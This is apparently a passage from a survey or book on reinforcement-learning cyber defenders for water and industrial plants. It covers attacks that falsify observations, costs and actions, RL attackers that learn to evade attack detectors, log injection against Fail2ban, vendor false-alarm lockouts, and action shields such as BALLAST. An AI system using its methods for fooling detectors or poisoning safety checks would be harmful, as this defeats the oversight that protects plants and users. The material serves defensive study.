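In *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up chapter, Huang and Zhu (2020) suggest defenses such as cryptography, backup communication channels and algorithms that discard corrupted feedback. An owner could also stop the agent from learning once it is in use. False costs would then not change its policy, but false observations would still affect its actions.

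### Choosing what to falsify

An attacker who can alter several signals must decide which to change and when. A false tank-level reading may cause no immediate harm but leave the tank so full that the next false reading causes an overflow. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that choosing the best attack is a sequential decision problem of the same kind that the agent solves.

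At each step, the attacker can interfere with the same four things as in a computer network: the state of the environment, the agent's observation, its action and its reward. In a water system, the attacker might change the state by opening a gate upstream to alter the actual water level.

To the attacker, the agent's fixed policy is part of the environment. The attacker's state is whatever the agent and the environment have exchanged so far in the current step, and the attacker's possible actions are the changes that are feasible and unlikely to raise suspicion. This defines a new Markov decision process, to which the attacker can apply any standard planning or RL method. Attackers who know the environment and the policy can calculate the best attack in polynomial time. Otherwise, they can learn it by practising.

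McMahan and colleagues treat each practice round as an attack on a new victim that uses the same policy. If a supplier sold identical controllers to many plants, an attacker could learn an attack on one plant and use it on another.

The experiment comparing the types of attack uses a 10 × 10 grid. The agent has 20 steps to get from one corner to the goal in the opposite corner. It earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 whenever it enters lava. Attacks are possible only in two unmonitored areas near the other corners.

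| Attack on the original policy | Agent's total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Change the agent's actual position | 0 |
| Falsify the observed position | −100 |
| Replace the chosen action | −160 |

Moving the agent did the least harm of the three attacks, although it looks like the most powerful. The attacker could put the agent into lava, but the agent saw where it was and left. Giving it a false position did more harm because the agent then walked into lava by its own choice. Replacing its actions did the most harm because the attacker could force it into lava however well it chose. The ranking could differ in another environment. In a water system, an attacker who can physically empty a tank may do more harm than one who can only misreport its level.

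McMahan and colleagues also calculated a policy for an agent that knows where attacks are possible. That agent takes a path between the two unmonitored areas and earns 3 even against the strongest attack. The defence didn't reduce the agent's reward because a safe path of the same length happened to exist. In general, finding even an approximately best defence is NP-hard when the attacker can falsify observations, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The problem is much easier if the agent can see the true state and the attacker can't falsify its observations. This is a reason to spend money on trustworthy level sensors before a cleverer agent.

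### Relying on an attack detector

The informed agent in DHALSIM had an error-free detector, but real detectors miss attacks, and an attacker can learn to make them miss more. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) tested this on physical equipment instead of a simulator. The testbed uses a Siemens industrial controller to mix liquids, and the controller operates the filling and discharge valves based on readings from a level sensor.

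The attacker consists of two RL agents. One decides when to attack and how long the delay lasts, and the other decides which control messages to delay. The messages arrive unchanged but slightly late, so the valves open and close at the wrong moments. The agents earn reward for disturbing the process and lose reward if their actions are easy to detect. The delays are meant to wear out the valves and spoil the mixture over time.

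Pasikhani and colleagues ran the attack against five types of neural-network detector and measured recall, the share of attacks that a detector catches. When the attackers knew nothing about the detector's design or inputs, recall fell by 17.34% to 27.61%. With partial knowledge it fell by 28.96% to 69.24%, and with full knowledge by up to 99.95%. Even the attackers who knew nothing about the detector had access to the plant's network, where they could watch the valve and level signals and delay messages.

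These experiments tested only detectors, so they don't show how much damage a defender with authority to act would have caused or prevented. They do show that a defender shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm as proof that there is no attack. If a detector normally catches 95 of 100 attacks, a reduction of the size measured for attackers without inside knowledge would leave it catching roughly 67 to 79, whether the percentages are relative or in percentage points. During the missed attacks, a defender like the informed agent would receive an attack bit of 0 and treat false readings as true. If it had trained only with a perfect detector, nothing in its training would have taught it to discount that bit.

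Repeated checks may not help much, because an attacker who has learned what the detector overlooks can produce the same kind of miss every time. An 18-hour attack in DHALSIM covers 108 readings, or six an hour. A detector that missed each one independently with a probability of 30% would almost certainly raise an alarm within the first hour, but misses produced by such an attacker are not independent.

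The percentages don't apply directly to the DHALSIM attacks, which changed the contents of messages instead of their timing. An apparent drop in a tank's level from 9 metres to 0.1 in ten minutes would be easy to catch by comparing it with the flow of water in and out. Pasikhani and colleagues excluded detectors based on such physical relationships from their study. They also expect timing attacks to work best in processes such as blending, dosing and filtration, where small delays look like normal variation. They suggest training detectors against the learned attackers.

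### Limits for damage that nobody can reverse

Several harms in these examples outlast the attack. A valve stays worn after the delays stop, and a plant may have to throw away a spoiled batch. Operators can't recover water that has overflowed, even if they restore the server that runs the pumps from a backup.

As in CAGE 2, the agent accounts for harm only through the penalty the designer chose. In the reservoir example, an overflow costs 30 per step and the reservoir can return to normal on the next step, so neither the penalty nor the simulation treats a flood as irreversible.

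No pump or valve setting is safe at all times, so an owner can't solve this by making the agent stop whenever it is unsure. In DHALSIM, leaving the pumps off eventually reduces the pressure in the pipes, and leaving them on can overflow the tanks. In the reservoir, shutting the valve is right when the water is at its lowest level but dangerous when the reservoir is full. The agent's permissions therefore have to depend on the state of the plant.

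Two rules would be enough to protect the reservoir: the agent may never shut the valve at the full level or open it at the lowest. The best policy already follows both rules, so they would not affect normal operation. Without them, the attacker's overflow policy has a true long-run cost of 150 from a full reservoir, compared with −26.61 for the best policy. With them, the agent has a choice only at the medium level. At worst, false costs would make it shut the valve there, raising the long-run cost from a full reservoir to about −0.2. The owner would lose nearly all the income, but the valve would still open whenever the reservoir was full.

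These rules work however much an attacker falsifies the costs, but only if the program that enforces them has the true water level. If the program reads the same sensor as the agent, an attacker who falsifies that sensor's readings can defeat both. The program therefore needs its own measurement, preferably from a device the attacker can't reach through the network.

Another way to limit the agent's authority is to keep some equipment out of its control. Huang and Zhu's reservoir has a second outlet that the agent doesn't operate, which releases water without generating electricity. An operator or a simple mechanical device could open this outlet when the reservoir is nearly full, even if the agent keeps the main valve shut.

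## Automatic blocking tools that locked out legitimate users

Simpler tools already in use ban addresses, disable accounts or delete files without human approval, and some have locked out legitimate users. Most follow fixed rules that people wrote, so their mistakes don't show what a learned policy would choose. But because a learned defender would rely on similar alerts and permissions, it could fail in some of the same ways.

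### Making Fail2ban ban the wrong address

Fail2ban is a free program that protects servers against password guessing. It searches the server's log files for failed logins, extracts the network address from each one, and bans any address with too many failures. It recognises the failed logins and their addresses using text patterns that its developers wrote.

Fail2ban has the authority to ban addresses based on a server's log, but the person logging in supplies part of the log line. A server that records a failed login also records the username, and a visitor can type anything as a username, including text that looks like a log entry about some other address. If the pattern Fail2ban uses to find addresses is too loose, it extracts that address instead of the real one and bans a computer that did nothing. The attacker doesn't need an account on the server or access to the log file.

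dcid.me's *Log injection*, a 2007 article by the security developer Daniel Cid, describes such attacks on Fail2ban and two similar tools, DenyHosts and BlockHosts. DenyHosts was the worst affected. It accepted a word meaning "every address" where it expected a single one, so an attacker who repeated the trick five times could lock everyone out of remote login. Cid's announcement, quoted in a mailing-list reply by Ormandy (2007), adds that this also bypassed white lists, the lists of addresses that a tool must never ban.

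The flaw kept coming back. Ormandy, who called the software "simply fundamentally flawed", had reported several such attacks a year earlier and warned the developers that there would be more. Cid (2007) answered that the developers of Fail2ban and DenyHosts had fixed the username trick, but that he had used a different log message, which the server writes when a visitor's program doesn't follow the login protocol. Fixes were also slow to reach users. In June 2007, two Ubuntu releases still included versions of Fail2ban with the 2006 flaw, according to Launchpad's *Denial of service through log injection in fail2ban* (2007).

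In 2013 the problem reappeared in Fail2ban's rules for the Apache web server. Katowicz-Kowalewski (2013), in *Fail2ban 0.8.9, Denial of Service (Apache rules only)*, reported that an outsider could get any address banned unless it was on the whitelist. The outsider only had to send a specially written web request, as Red Hat's *CVE-2013-2178 fail2ban* (2013) explains. MITRE's *CVE-2013-2178*, the official vulnerability record, lists four faulty configuration files in versions before 0.8.10. INCIBE's *CVE-2013-2178* (2013) rates the flaw as medium, at 5.0 on a ten-point scale.

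These records show what an attacker could do, but they don't identify any victims. The harm would depend on which address was banned. Banning a stranger's home connection might go unnoticed, but banning a payment provider or the administrator's own office could do more damage than the password guessing Fail2ban was meant to stop.

A learned policy would not remove this weakness. Du and Kiekintveld's defender, for example, receives counts of alerts but not the log lines behind them. If the alerting program attributes an alert to the wrong machine, the policy receives a false observation, however well it was trained. A learned policy might do better than Fail2ban if it had learned to look for other signs of an attack before acting. But Fail2ban is easier to repair, because someone can read the faulty pattern and correct it. In DenyHosts, one extra character would have fixed the pattern that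 Cid exploited.

### Blocking only on evidence that is hard to forge

Administrators were discussing forged evidence well before Fail2ban's flaws became known. In February 2000, Michael Rash warned on a mailing list about tools that automatically block the source of suspicious traffic. He pointed to a scanning program that can make its scans appear to come from other people's addresses. His message survives in a reply by Kopf (2000), *Automated IDS response*.

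Rash proposed blocking an address only after an attack that requires two-way communication. Someone using a false address normally can't complete such an exchange, because the replies go to that address instead. Kopf replied that at least one product already worked this way. Network Computing later gave similar advice and recommended keeping blocks short, since an innocent customer may be using the same address the next day.

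The two-way rule would not have protected Fail2ban, because Cid's attacker made a real connection from a genuine address and faked only the text that ended up in the log. Short blocks limit the harm from one mistake, but the attacker can send the same text again when the block expires.

A white list protects the most important addresses if the tool checks it against everything the final command would block. A command to block everyone, as in the DenyHosts case, also blocks the listed addresses, even though none of them appears in the command. A rule that stops a learned defender from isolating a certain server has the same gap if the defender can still isolate the machine that connects that server to the network.

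### What official guidance warns about

Larger organisations often use SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platforms, which run a prepared "playbook" when a particular kind of alert arrives. A playbook might isolate a machine, block some traffic or cancel a user's credentials. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (ASD's ACSC, 2025), guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre, warns that a badly configured platform may treat ordinary behaviour as an incident, isolate the user or system, and disrupt services. The shorter version for executives (ASD's ACSC, 2025) adds that automatic actions can get in the way of the people responding to an incident. According to NSA, the agencies that endorsed the guidance include those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

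The guidance says SOAR platforms are usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team and an established system for analysing logs. It also recommends involving in-house developers, who can judge how an automatic response would affect the organisation's own software, and lawyers or compliance staff. The main US guide to intrusion prevention, *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), dates from February 2007, and the standards agency NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without finishing it.

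Careful configuration by the customer can only do so much, though. In the next two incidents, the false alarm came from the vendor.

### The Microsoft Entra lockouts of April 2025

Microsoft Entra ID checks the sign-ins of people whose organisations use Microsoft's cloud software. In April 2025 it locked out legitimate users at many organisations after false alerts that their credentials had leaked.

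Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's explanation of the lockouts. On Friday 18 April, Microsoft discovered that its internal logs contained some users' refresh tokens, which let people stay signed in without re-entering their password, when it should have logged only information about the tokens. Microsoft cancelled the tokens as a precaution, but in doing so accidentally generated false alerts that the users' credentials might have been compromised. Entra then treated these users as high-risk and blocked them.

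The article's author was one of the people locked out. His audit log shows that at 05:01 UTC on Saturday 19 April, a component called MACE Credential Revocation forced him to sign in again, and Entra refused the sign-in because of his supposed risk. The component had first appeared in his organisation's system about a minute earlier. Many administrators and Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) blamed its release for the lockouts, but Microsoft's notice mentions only the tokens. The notice also dates the alerts to between 4 and 9 a.m. UTC on 20 April, which doesn't match the audit log. In TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025), a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the company had generated the alerts inadvertently and had notified every affected customer.

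Microsoft's notice refers to "a small percentage of users" without giving a number. The Office 365 article reports one blocked account in its author's organisation, and an administrator quoted by TechRadar had about half a dozen. *Microsoft Entra Lockouts Spark Concern Over New Security Feature Rollout* (Apostol, 2025) collects forum posts that suggest much larger effects, with about a third of accounts blocked at one service provider and over 20,000 alerts at another, but these figures are unverified.

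A single lockout was easy to reverse. The author unblocked his account by resetting his password, and administrators could mark users as safe. Petri advises administrators to check when each user's risk level last changed, so that they don't clear an account that someone has broken into. It isn't clear how long the last affected user had to wait. Microsoft promised a review of the incident, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft addresses Entra ID token logging issue alerts to protect users* (2025).

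Petri describes MACE as comparing users' password hashes (scrambled versions of their passwords) with leaked ones, and the published accounts don't suggest that a learned policy decided to block anyone. The incident is still relevant to learned defenders because the blocking worked as intended and only the alert was wrong. An agent trained with a perfect detector is least prepared for that error.

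Waiting for a second warning sign before blocking users with multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, could have prevented many of the lockouts. The administrator quoted by TechRadar found no risky sign-ins or other warnings for the blocked users, all of whom used multi-factor authentication. The delay would give someone with a stolen password more time, although according to the Office 365 article, leaked credentials aren't a huge problem for accounts with strong multi-factor authentication.

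### The Microsoft Defender shortcut deletions of January 2023

On 13 January 2023, Microsoft's Defender security software began deleting shortcuts, the icons people click to start programs, from Start menus, taskbars and desktops. A faulty update had made one of Defender's rules match shortcut files. The rule was meant to stop small programs inside Office documents from calling certain Windows functions.

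The incident began at 08:51 UTC, according to Microsoft notices reposted by the service provider AppRiver (2023). Microsoft finished releasing a corrected update at 18:03, a little over nine hours later. The update prevented further deletions but didn't restore any shortcuts, so Microsoft published a script that an administrator had to run on the affected machines. Woodgate (2023) says in Microsoft's guide, *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, that the steps recreated Start menu links for a "significant sub-set" of the affected programs. Microsoft closed the incident on 19 January, but the script had reached its fifth version by 23 January. ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update* reports that some users had trouble with Microsoft's scripts and wrote their own.

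Neither the notices nor Woodgate's guide gives the number of affected machines. The guide includes searches for finding the machines where the rule had acted, but customers with cheaper versions of the product couldn't use them and had to run a script on each machine instead.

Customers could run the rule in block mode, where Defender acted on a match, or in audit mode, where it only recorded the match. The faulty update did not harm customers who used audit mode. The comparison is unusually clean because both groups could receive the same false alarms but differed in whether the software had authority to act on them. Microsoft told customers to switch to audit mode while it worked on the fix. Customers who switched lost the rule's protection until they returned to block mode.

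Defender's rule was not learned either, but a vendor of learned defenders could make the same mistake by sending a faulty policy to all its customers at once. Releasing it to a few customers first would limit the damage. Microsoft said it would improve its testing and deployment, detect such problems sooner and prevent the rule from removing files it was never supposed to cover. The last change is a form of permission scoping. If the rule had been unable to delete shortcuts, its false alarms would have been only a nuisance for administrators.

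### Mistakes by learned filters

Some automatic blocking tools already use machine learning, mainly to filter email and web traffic. A model predicts whether a message is spam or a visitor is a program, and a fixed rule determines what happens next.

Two of the errors in the table below occurred in Microsoft's Exchange Online email service. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* covers the first, and BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) covers the second. The other three occurred at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other organisations' websites. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of the November incident. IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2025) copies the company's short notices about the October incident, and IsDown also copies those about the December one.

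| Start (2025) | Error | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Model took Adobe emails for spam | Legitimate emails marked as spam | 50 hours |
| 25 April | Model took emails from Gmail for spam | Legitimate emails in quarantine | About six days |
| 23 October | Wrong bot scores | Legitimate traffic classed as bots | About an hour |
| 18 November | Bot score of zero for all traffic on Cloudflare's older system | Customers' rules blocked legitimate visitors | About three hours until most traffic recovered |
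| 3 December | Wrong bot score of 1 | More blocked traffic | Fix within about ten minutes of the first notice |

The April errors are the clearest examples of a learned model's misclassifications taking effect automatically. The model misclassified Adobe's emails because they closely resembled spam. Microsoft fixed the Gmail problem by reverting to an earlier version of its model, and customers may also have been able to write rules that let Gmail messages through. People could still use their accounts, and the messages were quarantined rather than lost, so the harm was mostly delay.

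A change to database permissions, not the model, caused the November incident. The model scores each request, with lower scores meaning the sender is more likely to be a bot, and website owners write rules that block low scores. The change duplicated entries in a file the model needs, pushing the file over its limit of 200 entries, when the model normally uses about 60. Cloudflare's newer system failed and showed visitors error pages. The older system kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so a rule blocking scores below 30, for example, would have turned away every visitor.

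An automatic responder therefore needs to distinguish a detected attack from a broken detector. If bot scores suddenly drop to zero across all traffic, for example, a site owner could treat the drop as a fault and stop using the scores to block visitors. That would let bots in for a while, which may be acceptable for a shop but not for a site under heavy attack. Cloudflare planned to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks users' input, and to add more switches for turning features off everywhere at once.

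None of these models chose among actions such as isolating a machine or disabling an account. There appears to be no confirmed public case from 2025 or 2026 in which a learned or AI-driven response product isolated legitimate users' machines or locked them out of their accounts. This absence is only weak evidence that such incidents are rare, because a company has little reason to announce that its own security software cut off its staff, and a vendor can settle the matter privately.

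### Exclusion lists and undo functions

Microsoft already sells a product, Defender XDR, whose automatic attack disruption feature can disable user accounts and cut suspicious devices off from other machines. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* reports that the feature uses AI to identify attacks and can adjust containment to a device's role to protect critical systems.

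Microsoft says it first runs new detectors in audit mode, then releases them gradually while its experts monitor the results. Customers can exclude users, devices and addresses from automatic action, and their security teams can undo any action the product takes. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, someone re-enables the account or releases the device after the investigation is finished.

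Like Fail2ban's white list, an exclusion prevents false alarms from locking out an account, but it also prevents automatic containment if an intruder takes over that account. Microsoft advises against excluding user accounts, and only a global or security administrator can do so. A company might still reasonably exclude one emergency administrator account so that somebody can undo the other lockouts, but it would then need to monitor that account closely by other means.

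Undoing an automatic action works best when the action destroyed nothing. Re-enabling an account restores access in one step, but Microsoft had to rebuild the shortcuts that Defender had deleted. Even a complete reversal doesn't recover lost working hours, and it depends on someone noticing the mistake.

In one example published by Microsoft, 44% of the accounts that attack disruption had disabled were still disabled two weeks later. Microsoft concludes that these were stale accounts nobody needed, and that disabling them made the organisation safer. That is plausible, since an employee who couldn't log in for two weeks would probably complain. But some of the accounts may have belonged to people on leave, or to software that runs only once a month. Neither the 44% nor the remaining 56% is an error rate, because security teams also re-enable compromised accounts after securing them. To show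 how often the product locks out the wrong people, Microsoft would have to publish how many of the disabled accounts had never been used by an attacker.

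## An industrial defender whose actions must pass a safety check

The limits on an agent in a water plant have to change with the state of the plant, unlike an exclusion list, which always protects the same accounts and machines. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an RL defender with such changing limits. Before an action takes effect, a shield checks a forecast of the plant and rejects the action if the forecast comes too close to an alarm limit.

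The defender uses moving target defence, which means repeatedly changing the network addresses of the plant's machines so that an intruder's map of the network goes out of date. These changes can disturb the plant. In the test plant, the industrial computers that control pumps and valves read new commands every 500 milliseconds. If an address change delays or destroys a command while a valve is moving, the valve may stay in the wrong position until the next reading. The same fault does little harm when the plant is steady.

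The agent chooses only the target time until the next address change, between 120 and 600 seconds, and whether to shuffle the addresses freely or keep each machine in its own subnet. It has no command for operating a valve or isolating a machine. A separate fixed rule slows and then blocks any source that keeps contacting unused addresses, and the shield doesn't check these blocks.

### One address change, step by step

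A digital twin is a model that runs alongside a real plant and predicts its behaviour. BALLAST's twin is a neural network that learned from five days of plant records. Each proposed change goes through these steps:

1. The agent observes how unpredictable the recent addresses have been, how busy the network is, and a stability index. The index is 1 if the twin expects every safety variable to stay in the middle of its safe range, and 0 if it expects any of them to reach an alarm limit. The agent then proposes a change.
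2. The shield checks that the twin is sound, by comparing its estimates with the sensors and the sensors with the flow of water.
3. The twin forecasts the next ten seconds. The shield adds two safety margins to the forecast and checks that the result stays within the safe range.
4. The shield checks that the forecast is physically possible, given how fast the tank can fill and drain.
5. The shield estimates how long the network will need to install the change, and rejects anything over 50 milliseconds.
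6. If the change passes, new connections use the new addresses, while the old ones keep working for about 16 milliseconds so that messages already on their way can arrive. If it fails, the fallback leaves the addresses unchanged for another interval.

The check on the twin starts with the water balance of a tank:

r = |dV/dt − Q_in + Q_out|

Here dV/dt is the rate of change in volume according to the level sensor, and Q_in and Q_out are the flows that the valve and pump commands should produce. The plant usually has 2.5 cubic metres per hour flowing in and 1.8 flowing out, so the tank should gain 0.7 cubic metres per hour. If the sensor shows a gain of only 0.2, then r = 0.5, which is above the limit of 0.35. If the twin still matches the sensor, someone has probably falsified the readings and the twin has learned from them.

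In the opposite pattern, the water balance holds but the twin and the sensors differ by more than 5% of the width of a safe range, which suggests that the twin is faulty. The shield treats this as an attack only if the gap opened within an hour, because equipment wear causes the same gap over weeks.

For the forecast x̂, the shield requires that

x̂ ± (e₉₉ + ε) lies within the safe range

The margin e₉₉ covers the twin's errors and is set at their 99th percentile on records that the twin did not train on. The guard band ε covers the disturbance the address change might cause. One tank has a safe range of 500 to 800 mm, with e₉₉ = 11.4 mm and ε = 30 mm, so the forecast must stay between 541.4 and 758.6 mm. If the twin forecasts 770 mm, the shield rejects the change, even though that level is still 30 mm below the alarm limit. The shield applies the same test to the level of a second tank and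 to the acidity (pH) of the water.

After k seconds, the level can physically be anywhere from x + k·f_min to x + k·f_max, where x is the present level, f_min is the fastest draining rate (a negative number) and f_max is the fastest filling rate. A forecast outside this range suggests that the twin is poisoned or failing, even if the predicted level would be safe.

The fallback needs no forecast because it changes nothing. The pump controller in DHALSIM had no such option.

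### Results in a simulated water plant

Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues tested BALLAST on a simulation of the Secure Water Treatment testbed, connected to an emulated network of seven machines. The simulator uses physical equations and equipment data, so the twin is not a copy of the simulated plant it was tested on. In each of 50 half-hour runs, an attacker sent two probes per second to find the seven machines among 32 possible addresses. A safety violation was a tank level or pH outside its safe range in two consecutive readings, one second apart.

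The main comparison is with RL-MTD, an earlier RL defender that also chooses when and how to change addresses but has no twin. Tracking error measures how far the plant strayed from its target values.

| Defender | Probes that reached a machine | Violations in 50 runs | Tracking error | Lost packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No address changes | 99.5% | 0 | 0.042 | 0% |
| Change every 60 seconds | 35.2% | 16 (pH only) | 1.920 | 12.30% |
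| Change when a detector raises an alarm | Not given | 1 | 0.120 | 1.50% |
| RL-MTD | 12.4% | 5 | 0.920 | 5.90% |
| BALLAST without the shield | Not given | 8 | 1.250 | 7.20% |
| BALLAST | 14.8% | 0 | 0.048 | 0.08% |

The best evidence for the shield is that BALLAST had no violations with it and eight without it. If those eight fell in different runs, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The comparison with RL-MTD is weaker evidence. Five RL-MTD runs were affected and no BALLAST runs were, which could more easily be chance (p = 0.056). RL-MTD also switches addresses abruptly, without letting messages in transit arrive, so the shield may not be the only cause of the difference.

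The 50 half-hour runs total only 25 hours. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues calculate, with 95% confidence, that a violation would occur in at most 5.8% of runs. A real plant operates for 48 half-hours a day, so the result doesn't rule out violations in nearly three half-hours a day.

The shield made the defence slightly weaker. The attacker's probes reached a machine 14.8% of the time, compared with 12.4% for RL-MTD, because every rejected change leaves the old addresses in place for longer. The researchers infer from the training reward that the shield rejected about 10% of the agent's proposals. With no rejections, the agent would have earned about 3.5 points per step, but it earned 2.1. If m is the share of proposals rejected and each rejection earns −10, then 3.5(1 − m) − 10m = 2.1, which makes m about 10%. Rejections for slow installation earn −5, so the share would be about 16% if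 all rejections were for that reason.

The tests don't establish that the shield needs a forecast. An address change disturbs the network for tens of milliseconds, while a tank takes minutes to fill or drain, so a ten-second forecast may differ little from the current reading. A simple rule against changing addresses while a tank is above 758 mm might have worked as well. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run this comparison. A twin trained without the water balance had two violations and a smaller twin had one, which hints that forecast quality matters, but these counts are very small.

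BALLAST also can't stop an intruder who already knows the real address of a control computer. That person could operate a valve just as they could without BALLAST. The shield limits the damage the defender can do, so other protection is needed against intruders.

### Deleting, masking and vetoing actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to RL from formal methods, a field that uses mathematics to prove that programs behave as specified. The paper built on a 2015 proposal to attach a shield to a running system.

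In one of their examples, an agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre tank. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve can be closed again.

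The method finds such limits by treating the problem as a game. One player chooses the valve setting, and the other chooses the least favourable flow the model allows. A program calculates the set of states from which the first player can always avoid an overflow or an empty tank. The shield then permits an action only if every possible next state is in that set. If the model covers everything the real tank can do, this proves safety.

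BALLAST has no such proof. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues explain in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a hard guarantee needs a model covering all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, including its uncertainties. BALLAST's twin only estimates what will probably happen, and by definition about 1% of its errors on the test records exceeded e₉₉. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues say that their margins are not a formal guarantee.

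An owner who wants to withhold an action can delete it from the action set, mask it in certain states, or veto it after the agent chooses it. BALLAST leaves valve commands out of the agent's action set, so no false reading or forecast can make the agent issue one. Deletion is therefore the most robust limit, but it only suits actions the defender never needs. It would not work for Restore in CAGE 2, which the defender does need.

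A mask removes the forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Let φ(s, a) be 1 if action a is allowed in state s and 0 otherwise. The masked policy is

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) ÷ Σ_b φ(s, b) π(b | s)

If the policy would choose among three actions with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the mask forbids the first, the probabilities of the other two rise to 75% and 25%. The program has to check every action before each choice, which would mean 145 checks per step in CAGE 2.

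A veto has to check only the action the agent has chosen, but it needs a safe action to replace it with. The BALLAST paper calls its shield a mask, but in Krasowski and colleagues' terms it is action replacement, because the agent chooses first and the shield then replaces that choice with the fallback if necessary. Masks and vetoes depend on correct information about the current state, whereas deletion doesn't. All three reduce the probability of a forbidden action to zero, unlike the policy mixing that Mujtaba and colleagues tested on CAGE 2.

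### What the agent learns from a rejection

BALLAST's shield is part of the agent's training environment. When the shield rejects a proposal, the training program stores the action the agent chose, with a reward of −10 for an unsafe forecast or −5 for a slow installation. If it stored the fallback with that penalty instead, the agent would learn to avoid the fallback, which is to leave the addresses alone. When the twin fails its own check, the program stores nothing, because the failure is unrelated to the agent's choice.

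A designer could also give the rejected action the reward the replacement earned. The agent would then have no reason to avoid unsafe proposals, since the shield always corrects them. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield must stay in place after training with either method. A penalty discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop making them.

Penalties can also make an agent too cautious. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give the example of an agent that walks down a corridor towards a staircase. "Descend" is useless in the corridor, so training makes it less likely there. But the neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase, before the agent has ever reached it. Under certain conditions,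 the probability of choosing "descend" at the staircase is at most

e^(−K) ÷ n

where n is the number of actions and K grows with each training step before the agent gets there. A mask avoids this because a forbidden action has no effect on training.

The same thing could happen to a defensive action that is rarely allowed but occasionally essential, such as restoring the operational server. After enough penalties, the agent might not propose it even when the shield would approve it, and the shield can't propose it instead. The problem is probably smaller in BALLAST, because its agent has few options and the stability index helps it recognise risky changes. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues didn't test for it.

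Masks don't always work best, however. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) found that masks worked better than penalties as the number of invalid actions grew. But when Krasowski and colleagues compared safety methods on a simulated pendulum and a small drone, replacing unsafe actions gave the best average performance. Adding a penalty improved it further.

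It also matters when the shield is added. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents trained with a shield outperformed agents given one only after training, whose learned strategies could conflict with the shield. BALLAST's agent trained with its shield throughout and had no violations, even while it was still exploring. An agent without a shield had up to twelve violations per episode at the start and still had two or three later.

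### A factory defender with a short list of actions

*Hierarchical Adversarially-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a defender called HAMARL that relies more on restricted action sets. HAMARL protects a simulated factory with eight sections. Each section has a local agent that can wait, raise an alert, quarantine the section or install a patch. A coordinator can isolate parts of the network, install patches across the factory and reset machines.

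An attacker who fools one local agent can therefore make it shut off only one section. But quarantine is still disruptive, and eight agents that make the same mistake could stop the whole factory. According to Alqithami, high-risk actions such as quarantining every section trigger safety checks. The paper doesn't explain how these checks work, and it reports no test of them.

The reward encourages a local agent to respond even when an attack is unlikely. The agent earns 1 for responding to a real attack, loses 0.2 for a false alarm and loses 1 for missing an attack. If p is the probability of an attack, and we assume that correctly waiting earns nothing, then responding earns p − 0.2(1 − p) on average and waiting earns −p, so the agent should respond once p is above about 9%. The published formula has a single penalty for false alarms, and only the coordinator's reward counts downtime, so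 a local agent appears to be penalized no more for a needless quarantine than for a needless alert.

The coordinator's wider powers had no clear benefit in the tests. HAMARL and a version with independent agents and no coordinator both had 82% to 83% accuracy and a false alarm rate of about 6.7%. The coordinator might still have helped the factory recover faster, but Alqithami gives no figures for downtime or needless quarantines. Given the published results, an owner could reasonably leave out the coordinator's power to isolate and reset machines until someone shows that the factory needs it.

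### When the twin is wrong

BALLAST's shield can approve a harmful change or block a useful one if its twin is wrong. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues tested this by altering the twin's assumptions about the equipment while keeping the simulated plant the same.

| Error in the twin | Violations in 50 runs | Share of stray probes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.2% |
| Pump 10% less efficient | 1 | 87.5% |
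| Valve friction 15% higher | 3 | 82.1% |
| Combined wear | 5 | 78.3% |

With combined wear, BALLAST had as many violations as RL-MTD, which has no shield. It also flagged fewer of the attacker's probes to unused addresses, which the researchers attribute to the shield rejecting more changes. They warn that a plant can lose protection this way while appearing safe. They advise operators to treat a falling detection rate as a reason for maintenance. The twin needs retraining once drift exceeds roughly 15%.

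Attackers can exploit that retraining. In the poisoning test, the attacker could falsify up to 10% of the records used to retrain the twin. Without the checks on the twin, 78.5% of attacks led the shield to approve a change that took the plant out of its safe range, and 12.1% still did with the checks. The paper reports that each figure comes from 100 trials, but 100 pass-or-fail trials can't produce a fraction of a percent, so the exact procedure is unclear.

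The checks don't cover an attacker who changes the sensor readings and the command records together so that the water balance still holds. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues exclude this case because it requires access to both the plant's records and its control logic. Someone who had taken over an engineer's workstation might have that access. The researchers suggest comparing the level sensor with a second estimate based on measured flows, which would help unless the attacker could also falsify the flow meter.

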